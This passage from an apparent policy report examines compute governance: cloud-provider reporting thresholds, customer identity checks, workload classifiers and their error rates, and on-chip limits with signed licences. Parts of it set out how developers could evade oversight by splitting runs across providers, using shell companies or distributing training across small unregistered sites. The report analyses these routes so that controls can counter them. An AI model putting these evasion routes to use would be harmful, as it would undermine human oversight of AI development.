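| Cloud provider | A foreign customer's training run | Above 10²⁶ operations |
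| Developer | Its own training run, its protection of the weights and the results of safety tests | Above 10²⁶ operations |

To find foreign customers, a provider has to know who its customers are. In early 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who rent a single small server. A 2021 order by President Trump had already called for such checks to combat malicious hacking. Critics of such broad checks argued that they would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

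Heim and colleagues also found the rules too narrow for AI. The rules did not require providers to check American customers. The power to cut off access covered only foreign customers or jurisdictions with a record of malicious hacking, so nobody could use it to stop a training run on the grounds that the model might later be dangerous.

Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it. Ansari argues that the order still showed governments can administer reporting by cloud providers, although nobody tested the accuracy of the reports. Ansari's claim seems too strong for the identity checks, which were only a proposal when Heim and colleagues described them in March 2024.

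The thresholds now in force in the EU, South Korea and California bind the developer, which counts its own compute. According to Heim and colleagues, the EU required owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. That would cover a site with the example company's 128 nodes, but a building's total energy use does not identify a training run. The thresholds do not cover running a finished model, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate for that use. A training customer typically places one large order, whereas a model can receive millions of small requests, many of them from other programs.

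### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours do not show what a customer computed, so workload classification is a way of trying to identify the type of work from its physical traces. Training, for example, tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to or from the internet.

Writers on compute governance often cite an accuracy of 95% for software that classifies computing workloads. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), which used records from a research supercomputer at MIT. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), researchers made the labelled part of this dataset by running ten common types of neural network, so the 95% appears to measure how well software can tell these ten types apart. Ansari describes it as accuracy in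 identifying AI training, which is a different and more useful ability.

Heim and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, using more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud has. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The false-alarm rate was about 3%. If a provider checked 10,000 large jobs and ten were undeclared training runs, this classifier would raise about 300 false alarms. The provider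 could ask the flagged customers for an explanation, but it could not sensibly cut them off.

These results come from counters on the chip, which the provider can read in its own data centre. The counters are less useful when the operator owns the chips, because its software could report false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 from outside and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector could use this method without trusting the operator's software, but would need access to the building, and nobody has shown that it works across a whole cluster.

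### Work that no provider sees

Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres. When Google trains a model on its own machines, it is both customer and provider, so it can again rewrite the rules in the provider's control plane. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use as well, and Egan and Heim expect that this would need additional legal authority. For internal use, a duty to report would work about as well as any self-reporting does, but there would be no separate enforcement point.

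A cloud provider may not be fully independent of an AI developer even when the two are separate companies. Amazon and Google both have partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft has one with OpenAI. A provider that closed such an account would lose one of its biggest customers. It might do so if the law required it, but it has little reason to interpret the rules strictly in an unclear case.

A developer could also avoid the limits by splitting a training run among providers, much as it could among accounts. People have similarly avoided the rule that American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 by making several smaller ones, which is called structuring. If four providers each warn at 50% of the threshold, a customer who stays just below that level at all four can use almost twice the threshold without any warning. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also watch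 the rate of use. A customer with 10,000 GPUs for one week uses little compute in total but is clearly equipped for a large run.

Providers could compare their customer lists, although American competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A developer that uses a different shell company at each provider would still escape detection unless the lists included the real owners.

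Training across many small sites would avoid cloud providers. It used to be impractical because training needed a fast network. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then average their changes over an ordinary internet connection.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how far a wealthy developer could get by distributing training across small sites. It assumes that a treaty requires registration of any site with more computing power than 16 H100s, so the developer keeps every site below that size. The sites are connected at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than connections inside a data centre, and the developer has up to two years.

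| Training compute | Limit that it reaches | Cost of the hardware | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A proposed treaty's ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that developers could use unregistered hardware to exceed every existing or proposed threshold and to produce models as capable as the current leading ones. The second claim is less well supported, because by the simulation's measure the $3.8 billion run's effective compute is only about a fifth of its nominal compute, roughly the amount that went into GPT-4 in 2023.

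The simulation also covers training at a far larger scale than anyone has tried this way. Its main estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and the largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on. However, the methods are improving, and the largest published run did better than the simulation had predicted.

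As Rahman says, the extra cost makes the approach unattractive for now. Distributed training at 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as training in one place, and the registration rule it would evade is only a proposal. If governments adopted the rule, they would need other ways to find the hardware. Rahman considers limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic ineffective, and recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, and limits on both the memory and the computing power of unregistered sites. The registry looks most promising, because distributed training needs more chips to make up for the compute it wastes, and billions of dollars' worth of chips are hard to buy unnoticed.

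### A limit inside the chip

A chip that counted its own operations and blocked any beyond a limit would work at any provider or in any building. Ansari compares three designs.

The cheapest design would use the counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, instructions and data traffic. Engineers could add logic that stops the chip when a count reaches a set maximum. But Nvidia built these counters for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a determined owner.

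The second design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs and has an allowance that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the chip produces faults. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

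The third design is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors every instruction and all data that enter or leave. The processor can enforce rules more complicated than a simple count, and it erases its secret keys if somebody opens the case. This design is easier to protect because there is one case to harden, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

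In all three designs, the limit could come as a licence that an outside authority signs:

```
chip: 7f31...
random number from the chip: 90c4...
operations allowed: 1.0 × 10²¹
signatures: authority A, authority B
```

The chip generates the random number so that an old licence cannot be reused, as in remote attestation. It then checks the signatures against keys the manufacturer built in, and subtracts each operation from the allowance. The allowance in the example is roughly the number of operations an H100 performs in a month at 40% utilization. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip needs a new licence. In one proposal, a chip without a valid licence keeps running at 1% of its normal speed.

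Like an admission rule, a licence of this kind states a limit in machine-readable form, and the machine checks the limit before doing the work. The differences between the two come from where the check happens.

| | Admission rule | Provider's quota | Signed licence in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the limit | The company's administrators | The provider | Whoever holds the signing keys |
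| What it measures | What the job file states | Machines in an account | Operations on one chip |
| If the authority does not answer | The cluster blocks or admits new jobs, depending on a setting | New machines do not start | The chip slows or stops when its allowance runs out |
| A way around it | Another cluster | Another provider | Chips without the mechanism, or a physical attack |
| Correcting a faulty mechanism | New software | New software | Possibly new chips |

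The second row is the hardest problem for a limit on large models. Ten thousand chips that each use the allowance above perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. They might train one model or serve 10,000 unrelated customers, and the count on each chip would be the same in both cases. The authority would also have to know which chips work together. One proposal would allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips, but Ansari rates this as speculative, and better methods for distributed training would make it less effective.

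If licences were short and the signing service broke down, every chip whose allowance ran out would stop, including those in hospitals and universities. Longer licences would reduce this risk, but an owner who broke the rules could then keep using the chips for longer.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
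| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Ready now |
| Closing a cloud customer's account | Ready now |
| Identity checks on customers | Near term |
| Locating a chip by how fast it answers a signal | Near term, in software |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research |
| Runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

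The ratings are based on published literature, and Ansari chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed. The mechanisms rated as ready work through a cloud provider, while those that could bind a developer with its own data centre still need research.

On-chip limits would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started when the paper came out in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and spring 2034. Chips without the limits would remain in use until their owners replaced them. The plan also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, because governments can then require the limits to be built in at the factory. Ansari warns that production may no longer be this concentrated by the time the technology is ready.

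### Objections

The privacy objection is that providers would have to spy on their customers. Egan and Heim reply that a provider already knows a customer's chip-hours from billing and does not need to see code or data. This is convincing for counting compute but less so for workload classification, which aims to find out something the customer has not said. Heim and colleagues admit that detailed measurements could reveal something about a customer's data. A provider could limit such measurements to the few customers near a threshold and state in its terms of service what it collects.

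Commercial secrecy is a more serious problem, because several large providers also develop AI models. A developer that had to declare its next training run to its provider might reveal its plans to a competitor. A government could avoid much of the problem by receiving the declaration itself and giving the developer a signed receipt. The provider would check only the receipt, as in the Rego rule above, though it would still know how many machines the developer rents, as it does now.

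The third objection is that a few providers could decide who may develop AI, and a state that controlled the licence keys could switch off chips in other countries. Ansari considers the problem with remote switches political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to depend on another state that could disable their computers. Researchers have proposed requiring all or most of a group of governments to sign each licence. If all must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. A majority rule prevents that, but a majority could still act against one member. Ansari found no detailed design that resolves this.

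Small developers might also bear costs that large ones hardly notice. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, including customer checks. Egan and Heim answer that a high threshold would affect only a few customers, who can afford the cost. They estimate, for example, that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Their argument depends on the threshold staying high enough as computing gets cheaper, and they recommend reviewing it regularly. The argument would not have applied to the 2024 American proposal, which covered foreign customers of any size.

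Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim think the United States could limit this by agreeing on common standards with its allies and, as a last resort, by withholding chips from countries that refuse. Withholding chips may work while other countries need American ones, but it would give them a reason to make their own.
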